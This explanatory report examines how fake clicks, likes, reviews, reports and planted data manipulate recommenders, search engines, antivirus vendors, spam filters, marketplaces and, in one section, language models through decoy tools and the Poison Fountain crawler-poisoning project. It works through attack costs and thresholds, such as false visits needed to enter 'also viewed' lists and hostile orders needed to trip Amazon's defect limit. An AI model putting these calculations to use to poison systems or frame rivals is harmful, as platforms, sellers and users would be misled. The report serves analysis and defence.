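Rented accounts don't suit the optimised attacks that researchers have simulated on recommenders, because those attacks require each fake user to rate a particular combination of items, whereas a standard package supplies a number of likes for one post. An attacker who needs control over the accounts has to create or buy them. Verifying the 100,000 or so accounts that *IndirectAD* would need on a service with 100 million users would cost $12,000 at Amazon's average of 12 cents each, or almost $500,000 with Japanese phone numbers at $4.93 each. These sums exclude the work of giving each account a history and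 replacing those the platform removes.

Accounts with a history cost far more than new ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale, with median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Sellers often build large followings on these accounts before selling them, and 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid freelancers about $252 to open 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. The estimated cost of an attack can therefore differ by a factor of several thousand, depending on whether new accounts are good enough.

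### How false visits can change an "also viewed" list

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tested whether false activity changes recommendations on live websites. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site builds such a list from shared visits, in which the same person looks at two items.

Suppose a kettle's page has room for five other products, and the toaster in fifth place shares 40 visits with the kettle. If the shop ranked products only by shared visits, a blender with none would need 41, real or fake, to take the toaster's place.

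Real systems usually adjust for popularity, because a bestseller shares visits with almost everything. The similarity of items i and j is

s_ij = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

where w_ij is the number of shared visits and w_i and w_j are each item's total visits. In Google's published description of YouTube's system at the time, f multiplied the two totals. On the kettle's page, the kettle's own total affects every candidate equally and cancels out. A blender with v genuine visits, none of them shared with the kettle, therefore overtakes the toaster after m false shared visits if

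m / (v + m) > (toaster's shared visits) / (toaster's total visits)

If the toaster has 800 total visits, the right-hand side is 40/800, or 0.05. A blender with 100 visits then needs only 6 false ones, while a blender with 2,000 needs 106. Obscure items would be very easy to promote under this formula alone. YouTube excluded items below a minimum number of total visits, which makes this harder. With a minimum of 500, the blender with 100 visits would need 400 false ones before it could appear on any list.

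An attacker with a limited supply of false visits can do best by choosing pages with many viewers relative to the number of false visits each requires. Yang, Gong and Cai estimated each page's future audience from its past visits and used the estimates to choose pages. They demoted items by promoting others above them, which took more false visits.

The attack ran on five sites for three weeks from a single computer, with 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. On YouTube, it made about 2,400 false shared visits every 12 hours. A promoted video appeared in the lists beside more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had over 600,000 past views between them, which indicates the size of the potential audience but not how many people saw the promoted video. Promotion and demotion each worked on more than half of the selected pages.

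The results were weaker on the shopping sites. eBay gave much more weight to visits by registered users than to anonymous ones, so the team had to open ten accounts. The attack reached fewer pages than on YouTube and failed on a larger share of its targets. Yang, Gong and Cai attribute this to having to guess how many fake visits each page needed, because eBay did not display view counts.

Amazon showed a list based on views only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases. The attack got items onto some of these lists, but once a product sold more, Amazon replaced its list with one based on purchases. The researchers did not attack the purchase-based lists because that would have required buying the products. A seller with a large budget could buy them, but each false signal would cost far more than a page view.

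Yelp's lists had only three slots, and a promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 other restaurants on average. On LinkedIn, the team worked with the accounts of five real members, and a promoted person appeared beside about 15 more profiles than before. The absolute numbers partly reflect how many pages were available. The LinkedIn test covered about 1,200 people, while the team collected about 100,000 videos on YouTube.

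The paper describes no comparison group of untouched items, so some promoted items might have gained places anyway. This can hardly explain the YouTube result, because a randomly chosen video is unlikely to join 200 lists in three weeks without promotion. The experiment's age is a larger problem, because recommenders and fraud controls have had nine years to change and no later published test appears to repeat the attack on live sites. The closest later evidence from a working service comes from actual fraud on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

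The 2017 results suggest some defences with few drawbacks for a site. In a simulation, showing view counts only in bands of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer calculate how many visits each page needed. Visitors could still see roughly how popular an item was.

### What the purchase tests don't measure

The NATO researchers recorded whether a purchased like was still visible after four weeks, but not whether it had led the platform to show the post to more people. Yang, Gong and Cai measured where items appeared, but not whether real visitors clicked on them. Neither experiment measured whether fake engagement led to genuine views or sales.

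The survival rate of bought likes therefore doesn't prove that buying them works or fails. The platform may still display likes that it no longer counts in its rankings, and a model may have trained on the likes, or genuine users may have noticed the post, before the platform deleted them.

Purchased likes might attract the wrong audience. The accounts in the NATO experiment also promoted cryptocurrency scams and other paid content. A recommender that learns from these accounts could link a new kettle to cryptocurrency schemes and show it to people who like them. The co-visitation attack avoids this problem because the attacker chooses which items to connect. If platforms learn from rented accounts, a buyer could get many likes that are never removed and still reach few potential customers.

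Researchers could close much of this gap by publishing a large set of similar posts, buying likes for a randomly chosen half, and comparing how many genuine views each half receives. They would have to avoid buying views, because the platform's counter would mix those with genuine ones, and they would have to check that the providers had not added any. The NATO design already includes the posts, purchases and follow-up, but it lacks a control group of posts without purchases and a count of real readers.

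For comments, survival on the platform is a better guide to influence, because a shopper can read and believe a false comment about a product whether or not the recommender uses it.

### Download counts and stars

People who build machine learning systems also rely on counts. A developer choosing among thousands of free models or code libraries may sort them by downloads, or by stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. If an impostor inflates the count for a poisoned model, more developers may find it and build on it. Fake engagement would then help spread the model even though no system trained on the false counts.

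In *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019), researchers published their own app and bought fake downloads for it. Agencies sold such downloads to app marketers and developers, and download farms supplied them using large numbers of real or simulated phones. Sellers priced them by the ten thousand. One reason to buy them is to raise an app's rank in the store's search results, where genuine users may find it.

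Phone verification does not prevent fake downloads if a site counts downloads by people without an account, as many sites do. The site could count only downloads by registered users, or count each user once, but either change would miss much of the genuine use by automated systems. Developers can protect themselves better by checking who signed a model than by trusting its download count.

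## Cases of firms planting false data for rivals that copied them

A firm whose output is copied by a rival can put something false into that output and wait for it to appear in the rival's product. This is easier than getting fake likes past a platform that is trying to remove them, because the rival collects the false data itself. In eWeek's *Microsoft: Google Worried About Bing*, Matt Cutts of Google compares this to a map maker who draws a fake street to see whether anyone copies it. One fake street does little harm, but a map full of them would mislead the copier's customers. Firms have admitted to small tests of this kind, but the one accusation of large-scale sabotage remains unproved.

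### Google's invented searches

In 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was giving surprisingly good results for misspelled words. One example was "torsoraphy", a misspelling of tarsorrhaphy, an operation on the eyelids. Google corrected the spelling and put Wikipedia's article on the operation first, and Bing put the same article first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google also found that the two engines' top results matched markedly more often than before.

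Google suspected that Microsoft was learning from what people clicked on in Google's search results. Microsoft's Bing toolbar and Internet Explorer's Suggested Sites feature sent Microsoft the addresses of pages that users visited. The address of a search results page contains the query, and the next address is usually the result the user chose. Pairing the two produces an engagement signal that another search engine can use.

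To test this, Google made up about 100 searches that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and made its own engine show an unrelated page at the top for each. About 20 engineers took laptops home with the toolbar and Suggested Sites switched on, entered the invented searches on Google and clicked on the planted results. They started on 17 December 2010, and by 31 December Bing was showing some of the planted pages for the same searches. A search for hiybbprqag brought up a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre, according to CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft*. Danny Sullivan disclosed the test on 1 February 2011 in Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*. He reported that seven to nine of the searches had worked, depending on when Google checked.

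Rare searches made the test easy because Bing had almost nothing else to go on. A search engine scores page p for query q by combining many signals. In simplified form,

score(q, p) = Σ w_k s_k(q, p)

where s_k is the strength of signal k, such as the words on the page or the links pointing to it, and w_k is its weight. Suppose that the leading pages for "movies" score between 40 and 50 on other signals, and clicks recorded at Google add at most 1. Those clicks will rarely change the order. For "hiybbprqag", every other signal is zero, so a page that scores 1 from clicks comes first, unless Bing requires a higher minimum. A planted page that appears in Bing therefore proves that the clicks have some weight, but not how much.

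Microsoft did not deny using the clicks. In Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011), Harry Shum, who led Bing's development, wrote that click data was a small part of more than 1,000 signals and that users had agreed to share it. He called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt". The next day, in Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), his colleague Yusuf Mehdi denied that Bing copied any competitor's results and called the test a "honeypot" attack and a type of click fraud.

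Microsoft gave a fuller explanation in Search Engine Land's *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*. It said Bing pooled users' searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and had no signal specific to Google. Google's contribution was large because so many people search there. Microsoft attributed the change in October to a new ranking algorithm. Sullivan thought the low success rate supported Microsoft, since Bing had used the planted clicks for only about 9% of the searches even when it had no other signal.

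In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts replied that Google had picked rare searches because they were the easiest to test, and that it suspected the practice affected many other searches. He also pointed to a paper on spelling by Microsoft researchers. They had worked out how search engines' web addresses record that a user accepted a suggested spelling, and had deliberately extracted about 3 million corrections from browser logs. The paper doesn't prove that Bing used the results.

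Google's engineers entered all the invented words on Google's own page, so their test couldn't show whether Bing treated Google differently from other sites. Entering similar words in an unrelated shop's search box would have helped answer that. The test also couldn't measure how many ordinary Bing results depended on Google's. But, unusually for this field, both companies agreed that 20 people had changed a commercial search engine's output within two weeks by supplying it with false clicks.

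Google had no obvious legal remedy. Amit Singhal, who oversaw its ranking algorithm, hesitated to call Microsoft's practice illegal. *Bing Is Not Google*, a post on the blog of the law review MTLR, argued that copyright probably protects the order of Google's results, but that a claim might fail because Bing used the results as just one variable.

### Tests that antivirus firms admit

Antivirus firms also learn from one another, largely by agreement. As the number of malicious programs grew, they licensed each other's detection software, exchanged samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects verdicts on files and shares them with security companies. A firm could save work by adopting a competitor's verdict without examining the file.

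Kaspersky Lab, a large antivirus firm in Moscow, complained in 2010 that rivals were copying its verdicts, and publicised an experiment to prove it. According to Reuters, Kaspersky created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were calling the files dangerous too. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says instead that a German computer magazine created the files. In its own statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) acknowledges a single experiment with 20 clean files. The numbers would agree if Kaspersky gave false verdicts on ten of the 20 and used the other ten for comparison, but none of these accounts confirms that. Kaspersky says that the files were useless as well as harmless, so flagging them disrupted nobody's computer, and that it gave the files to journalists afterwards.

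Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm had run a similar test. It slightly modified clean files, sent them to testing laboratories, and told the laboratories the files were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products flagged them.

Kaspersky's test is better evidence of copying than Dr.Web's because Kaspersky attached a false verdict to files that gave other firms no reason to reach the same conclusion. Dr.Web never called its files malicious, so the first seven products to flag them presumably made their own mistake. Products that flagged them later may have copied that verdict, but some may have made the same mistake independently.

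### The sabotage that two former employees alleged

In August 2015, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had also secretly attacked its rivals. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of the Reuters story, they said that for more than ten years, and most actively from 2009 to 2013, Kaspersky tricked Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging clean files as malicious. Its researchers allegedly spent weeks or months at a time studying how the rivals' software detected viruses. The former employees said that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller firms that he thought were imitating his products.

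They described one technique in which Kaspersky's engineers added malicious code to a common, legitimate file and anonymously sent the altered file to VirusTotal. A rival's software would then correctly flag the altered file. But if its detection rule relied on features the altered file shared with the original, the software would also flag the clean original on customers' computers.

In this attack, the rival labels the altered file correctly but makes a mistake when it generalises from that file to others, whereas in the 2010 experiment Kaspersky supplied a false label. The attack is data poisoning in the strict sense if the rival's software learns its rules from such files. If an analyst writes the rules by hand, the altered file misleads the analyst.

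Someone certainly carried out such attacks. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer code on many customers' computers. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's anti-malware research director, took about six hours to discover that someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate file that closely resembled the printer code. His team later found thousands of good files that someone had altered. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former technology chief recalled about four waves of bad samples a year over four years, the last in early 2013.

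The evidence from these incidents doesn't show who was responsible. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the attacker, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, so outsiders could not check their account against the files and dates the victims had recorded. The years they gave match AVG's experience, but others in the industry could have known when those waves occurred.

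Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. According to Reuters, Kaspersky's software then misclassified files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Leading antivirus firms met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and in 2015 Kaspersky said it was still unclear who was behind them. This doesn't clear Kaspersky, since a firm can be both a victim and an attacker, but if its account is true, at least one other party was using the method.

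Sharov also doubted the accusation. He argued that nobody can fool a firm in this way if it analyses every file itself, and he questioned why the former employees had come forward when relations between the United States and Russia were worsening. His first argument explains which firms were vulnerable but has little bearing on who attacked them. The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky resented copying and knew how easily a false verdict could spread, but not that the company went on to commit sabotage. Besides the word of two unnamed people, the evidence for sabotage includes a later Reuters report on company emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky urged an attack on AVG. KrebsOnSecurity lists that report under a headline about a threat to "rub out" a rival. Such emails would be evidence of a motive, but not proof that anyone at the company altered files to carry out the threat.

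### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Developers of language models have a similar dispute over distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies supported its conclusions, but it did not publish that evidence. Anthropic accepts that distillation is often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller version of its own model.

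Anthropic also said that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for customers, but it gave no details. Five weeks later, it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes how developers copied and studied the code within hours.

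A developer who writes as alex000kim described a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, meant to hinder distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Claude Code gives its language model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands, with a definition of each. When the setting is on, Claude Code requests that Anthropic's servers add definitions of tools that don't exist. If a rival trained a model on recordings of such sessions, the model might learn to call the imaginary tools and fail at tasks that a real tool would have completed.

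The leak included only the code that runs on the user's computer. It shows that Anthropic built a way to request decoys and could control the setting remotely, but not whether Anthropic ever used decoys against a copier or what its servers would have added. It is also unclear how the decoys would have entered a rival's training data. If the servers add them after the request arrives, a recording of traffic on the user's side would contain none of their definitions, only whatever traces they left in Claude's answers.

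Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging the release caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data was exposed. Its statement did not mention the decoys. Nobody has shown that a decoy reached a rival's model or changed its behaviour. A few decoys might be enough in principle, since Souly and colleagues needed few examples to plant a simple behaviour by fine-tuning. A rival that inspected its data might well notice tools that don't exist. Verifying the data's origin would not expose the decoys, because they would have come from Anthropic.

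The source code contained another measure against distillation, in which the server replaces the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary. According to alex000kim, this applied only to Anthropic's own staff. It would make recordings less informative without adding anything false. It would also fit Anthropic's complaint that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

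Developers can't easily make answers useless for training, because copiers receive the same text as customers. A wrong answer that spoils a copier's data would also spoil a customer's work, so the developer has to change something that copiers need more than customers do. Detailed reasoning is a candidate, since a model can learn a method from it, while many customers want only the finished program. But hiding the reasoning makes Claude's work harder for careful customers to check.

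### Protesters and insiders

Poison Fountain, whose faulty code mostly passed a published training-data filter in earlier tests, is a protest project with no copied product to protect. Its members consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the project, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to its material in their pages for crawlers to collect. One anonymous source told the technology news site The Register that members work for major US AI companies. No public evidence shows that the project has damaged a model, and TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and review data before training on it.

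Google planted false results on its own site and could identify the one competitor that took them. Poison Fountain instead offers its material to every crawler, including those of researchers who have copied nothing from its creators. If a model learned from the material, the project would have succeeded, but that would not be evidence that the model's developer had broken any rule.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. A person with access to training runs can disrupt them directly, without planting data for a crawler to find, so checks on outside data offer no protection against this kind of attack. Limiting what each employee can change and recording who changed what are more useful.

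### Detection, defence or attack

Cutts likened the 100 searches to a fake street, and Mehdi called them click fraud. Both descriptions are fair, because Google's staff clicked on results they had no interest in so that a competitor's system would learn something false. Their aim was to find out whether it was learning from them. A firm's purpose determines how much false data it needs and who is likely to come across it.

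A firm needs very little planted data to detect copying. An independent search engine had practically no chance of choosing the same unrelated page for a nonsense word, so even one match would have been strong evidence. But a success rate of 7% to 9% on words that nobody searches for would have been useless to someone trying to make Bing worse. A firm that only wants proof can also choose bait that customers are unlikely to see. Google programmed its planted pages to disappear from its own results if any of the invented searches became mildly popular, although it had no such control over Bing.

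To defend itself by making copying unprofitable, a firm has to spoil enough of the data a rival copies to make the rival's product worse. This also harms the people who use that product, even though they copied nothing. One of the former Kaspersky employees described the alleged campaign as "also damaging for users' computers".

| False data | Who admits to planting it | Who else might be affected |
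|---|---|---|
| Google's invented searches | Google | Bing users who type a nonsense word |
| Harmless files with false verdicts | Kaspersky Lab | Hardly anyone, since the files had no use |
| Altered copies of common software | Nobody | Owners of the genuine software |
| Decoy tools | Nobody has confirmed their use | Claude Code's customers and users of a rival's model |
| Poison Fountain's code | Its anonymous authors | Anyone who runs faulty code from an affected model |

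The firm that plants the data may also misjudge who is copying. Antivirus companies set up their exchanges to rely on one another, and an altered file could mislead a partner acting in good faith as easily as a freeloader. Many smaller firms followed Microsoft's verdicts, so the effects could spread further, and the former employees gave this as a reason for targeting Microsoft. Security companies have since become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spend more on weeding out false alarms. This protects their customers but loses some of the savings from sharing work. Decoys in Claude's outputs could similarly end up in a public collection of conversations and reach developers who never had a Claude account.

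False data can also harm companies that train no models. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search tool gave users the false answer that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on the tool's poor handling of its sources and partly on members of a Reddit forum who invent stories to mislead AI models. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The story probably came from pages the tool had fetched, not from training data.

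A firm that plants false data only to test for copying can repair most of the harm by disclosing what it planted. Google published examples of its invented searches and said it would remove the code behind them, and Kaspersky handed over its files, so competitors could correct the false entries. A firm that wants to keep degrading a copier's product can't disclose its false data, because the copier would then know what to delete. Its silence also leaves the copier's customers, and anyone else who received the data, without a warning.

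## Cases of fake clicks, reviews and reports used against deployed systems

On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, groups of hired workers make money from false co-visits like those Yang, Gong and Cai tested in 2017. The workers click on popular products and on the low-quality product they want to promote. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) called this the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack and described their paper, *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, as the first research on detecting it.

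### Coordinated clicks on Taobao

Researchers from several universities and Alibaba later studied a larger sample of the site's data. In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 3,085,653 links between 996,090 users and 381,611 products, where each link records a user's clicks on a product. Experts had labelled 0.62% of the links (about 19,000) as fraudulent and 3.53% as legitimate. The other 96% were unlabelled, so the sample doesn't show what share of Taobao's clicks are false. In a second dataset, from a public contest to detect the attack, 2.86% of about a million links were labelled as fraudulent.

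The average product in the larger dataset had links to only about eight users, so a few dozen workers could outnumber the genuine visitors to an obscure product. Fang and colleagues' formula also predicts that false data has the most effect for such products.

Working in groups saves the workers time but makes them easier to find. Each worker clicks on many products within a short period, often the same ones as the rest of the group, so the links between them form an unusually dense cluster. In an offline test, Yu and colleagues' detector found 98% of the labelled false clicks, and 93% of the clicks it flagged were false. The 2021 method found all of the false clicks, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

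These experiments measured detection, so they don't show how many shoppers saw or bought the promoted products. Sellers kept paying, which suggests that they expected a profit, but a seller can't easily tell whether a rise in sales came from the clicks.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Email users can correct a spam filter by marking a message as "not spam". If the provider trains its filter on these corrections, spammers can open accounts and submit false corrections to mislead it. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate mail. He counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

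The spammers were trying to poison the next version of the filter, but they had no rival to harm. Bursztein gives no figure for how much extra spam, if any, got through. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so shifting one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam in.

He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If the weight halved every time, a user's reports would add up to

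1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … < 2

however many the user sent. Ten thousand accounts that each sent 100 reports would then have less influence than 20,000 separate users, instead of counting as a million reports. The spammers could make up the difference only by opening more accounts.

Bursztein also suggests running each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages before release. Either check should reveal a broad shift in the filter, but both would probably miss a shift that affected only one company's newsletters, unless the collection included them.

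People also use false feedback to make a system treat good content as bad. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. Their motive wasn't commercial, but Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to "take out" a competitor. He advises designers to assume somebody will eventually use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

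### Blocks and reports on Twitter

A similar weakness at Twitter is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *CVE-2023-29218* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a group of accounts could lower another account's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. The entry covers the recommendation code Twitter had published, in versions up to 31 March 2023. It first appeared on 3 April, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The weakness is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, or high, because an attack needs no special access and can make a service unavailable to the victim, though it doesn't expose or alter any data.

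The entry also states that people used the method in March and April 2023. It names no attacker or victim and doesn't measure how much reach anyone's posts lost. It cites a report posted on the site where Twitter had published the code. The entry shows that someone told the catalogue's maintainers about real attacks, but not that the attacks worked, and nothing in it suggests that business rivals carried them out.

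Twitter disputed the classification, replying that it had deliberately let users block and report accounts and let those actions affect ranking. The two positions are compatible, because blocks by genuine users help a platform recognise spam and harassment, while coordinated blocks can harm an innocent account. A platform could give less weight to accounts that act together, but many genuine users also act at the same time when a post offends them.

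### Praise bought for a competitor

In August 2018, the rifle scopes that Zac Plansky sold on Amazon received 16 five-star reviews overnight, according to Josh Dzieza's *Dirty dealing in the $175 billion Amazon Marketplace*. His scopes normally got one review a day, and Plansky noticed that many of the new ones referred to a different product. He reported them to Amazon, and most of them disappeared within days. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, froze the funds in his account and removed all his listings.

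Dzieza concludes that a rival had bought the reviews to frame Plansky, who was suspended even though he had reported them himself. Plansky's report supports that conclusion, because a seller who had paid for fake reviews would have had little reason to point them out.

Other sellers besides Plansky were also targeted. Ritholtz (2018) quotes a passage from the article about sellers who had found that fake reviews worked better when they bought them for competitors than for themselves, and who wanted the fakes to be as obvious as possible. If Amazon suspends the competitor, the attacker's product moves up in the search results.

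The attack depends on the platform penalizing sellers severely. In 2021, Amazon removed several popular electronics brands. Which?'s *Amazon suspends China-based brands linked to fake review activity* (2021) cites an estimate that hundreds of top Chinese sellers had also been removed for breaking rules on reviews and other matters. Those sellers' combined sales had exceeded $1 billion a year.

A platform has good reason to punish sellers harshly. Suppose a seller pays C for fake reviews of its own product, gains G if they survive, and suffers a penalty P if the platform catches it, which happens with probability d. The expected profit is

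(1 − d)G − C − dP

If fake reviews cost a seller $200 (C), bring in $1,000 when undetected (G) and have a 50% chance of being detected (d), the seller's expected profit is $300 when the platform only deletes the reviews it detects. A penalty worth $5,000 turns this into an expected loss of $2,200. But a rival can trigger the same penalty by buying a few fake reviews for the seller's products, and a filter that detects more fake reviews makes this attack more reliable.

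The penalty also changes who buys the most obvious fakes. Sellers who promote their own products learn to avoid them, while rivals seek them out. If r is the share of fake reviews that rivals buy, and a and b are the shares of obvious fakes among those bought by rivals and by owners, then the chance that a rival bought an obvious fake is

r a / [ r a + (1 − r) b ]

Suppose rivals buy 5% of all fake reviews and make every one obvious, while owners buy the rest and let 5% of theirs look obvious. Rivals would then be behind 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or 51%, of the obvious fakes. These invented figures show how framing could be rare overall and still account for about half of the cases that look easiest to judge.

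Bursztein reports "countless cases" in which attackers added fake engagement to legitimate content, either to hide which content was their own or to get an innocent user penalised. He therefore advises platforms not to assume that the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes bought them, and to check whether feedback is authentic before combining it with other evidence. For reviews, a payment from the seller to the reviewer would be much better evidence than suspicious wording, but such payments are hard for a marketplace to see because they often happen elsewhere.

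### Safety rules, trademark claims and counterfeit complaints

Amazon's other protections have the same weakness, since each lets an outsider's report trigger a penalty. Amazon tightened its safety rules after some hoverboards exploded in 2016. Longreads, quoting Dzieza's article, describes sellers who then bought each other's products, set them on fire and posted the photographs in reviews. Amazon also gave trademark owners tools to remove sellers who infringed their brands, and dishonest sellers used those tools against competitors. Schneier's *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* quotes another example, in which sellers with access to distributors' accounts changed the pictures and text on a rival's listing or moved it to an irrelevant category.

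| What Amazon wants to prevent | False evidence against a rival | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers buying reviews | Obvious five-star praise | Suspension and frozen funds |
| Dangerous products | Photographs of a fire the attacker started | Suspension over safety |
| Trademark infringement | A claim that the rival infringes a brand | Quick removal of the rival |
| Counterfeit goods | Complaints from people posing as customers | A demand for documents, or suspension |
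| Poor service | One-star feedback and refund claims | Loss of the right to sell |

A more recent complaint combines the last two. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* describes an anonymous forum post from about July 2026. The seller wrote that several linked accounts had placed orders, demanded refunds and left one-star feedback, then claimed that his goods were counterfeit. He sent Amazon his invoices, and Amazon reinstated the listing. The same accounts then placed more orders, cancelled them within hours and left more one-star feedback. Amazon suspended his whole account three days after reinstating the listing.

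The seller blamed a competitor he had been undercutting on price. Amazon's representative said instead that some brands require written permission to sell their goods, even when invoices prove the goods are genuine, and that Amazon may keep an account under review until it sees that permission. PPC Land found no public resolution, so the case shows how such an attack could work but doesn't establish that one took place.

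Small sellers have less room for error. Amazon's order defect rate is the share of a seller's orders that led to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a disputed card payment. A seller whose rate passes 1% risks losing the right to sell. If a seller has N genuine orders, g of them defective, and an attacker adds m orders that all count as defects, the rate passes the limit when

(g + m) / (N + m) > 0.01

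A seller with 300 orders and two genuine defects would exceed the defect limit after two hostile orders, while a seller with 30,000 orders and 200 genuine defects would exceed it after 102. The attacker needs about fifty times as many purchases against the larger seller, even though both have the same rate of genuine defects. Amazon's automatic checks for abusive feedback could raise the number needed in either case.

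Since July 2025, customers have been able to leave seller feedback as a star rating without a comment. A seller who receives one star this way has no text to dispute and can no longer use the standard appeal. The alternative procedure requires more evidence.

The head of a firm that manages sellers' accounts has also argued that certain phrases in reviews cause Amazon to hide a listing automatically. PPC Land points out that he inferred this from what happened to sellers, and Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

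### Is sabotage common?

Most of the visible trade in fake engagement promotes the buyer's own products. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* monitored five online markets for fake Taobao transactions daily for two months. More than 11,000 sellers posted 219,165 tasks there to improve their shops' reputations.

Amazon sellers also trade free products for five-star reviews. UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews* describes how Rajvardhan Oak, a doctoral student, saw a Facebook advertisement for a free robot vacuum cleaner. The buyer had to purchase it, leave a five-star review and then collect a refund. After he clicked, Facebook showed him many similar offers. Firms also sell promotion, and Schneier's *Amazon Is Losing the War on Fraudulent Sellers* quotes prices of up to $10,000 a month for help reaching the top of Amazon's search results.

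Most evidence of sabotage is anecdotal. PPC Land found four related threads on Amazon's seller forum and cautioned that "four threads is not a dataset". The Week's *5.3 million Amazon reviews are fake, paid for by third-party sellers* reports that some sellers send people to leave one-star reviews on competitors' products. The headline estimate can't be used to measure this sabotage because it conflicts with other numbers in the article and doesn't separate attacks on rivals from sellers' praise for their own products.

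Sellers have an economic reason to prefer promoting their own products to sabotaging a rival, because sabotage also benefits other competitors. Suppose a rival has 20% of a market and the attacker has 10%. If the rival disappears and its customers spread across the other sellers in proportion to their size, the attacker gets one in eight of them. That raises its share by 2.5 percentage points, while competitors who took no risk gain 17.5 points. When only two sellers compete, the attacker gets all of the rival's customers. Amazon often puts several sellers of the same item on one page and gives one of them the main purchase button. Sabotage is most profitable on these pages, and the British seller thought he was attacked because he had won that button.

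Counting fake engagement doesn't show how common sabotage is, because the count usually depends on an assumption about who paid. If a rival buys obviously fake praise for Plansky's scopes, a researcher may count it as Plansky's self-promotion. Amazon made the same mistake, if Dzieza is right, and its figure for removed sellers could include others who were framed by rivals.

The Taobao researchers watched the markets where sellers ordered fake transactions, so they didn't have to guess from the wording of a review whether it was false. They identified the shops of about 4,000 of these sellers and compared how fast their reputations grew with the growth for 4,000 randomly chosen legitimate sellers. The comparison is imperfect because sellers who buy fake transactions may be newer or more ambitious than average, in which case their reputations would have grown faster anyway. Some of the supposedly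 legitimate sellers may also have bought transactions elsewhere.

Sabotage through bad reviews leaves no such public order book, but a statistical comparison could still reveal it. Suppose one travel site accepts hotel reviews from anyone, while another accepts them only from people who booked through it. False reviews are cheaper to place on the open site. They should also be more common for hotels with a close competitor next door, since that competitor has the most to gain. Let O be the percentage of one-star reviews on the open site and V the percentage on the site that requires a booking. An estimate of sabotage is then

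(O_near − V_near) − (O_far − V_far)

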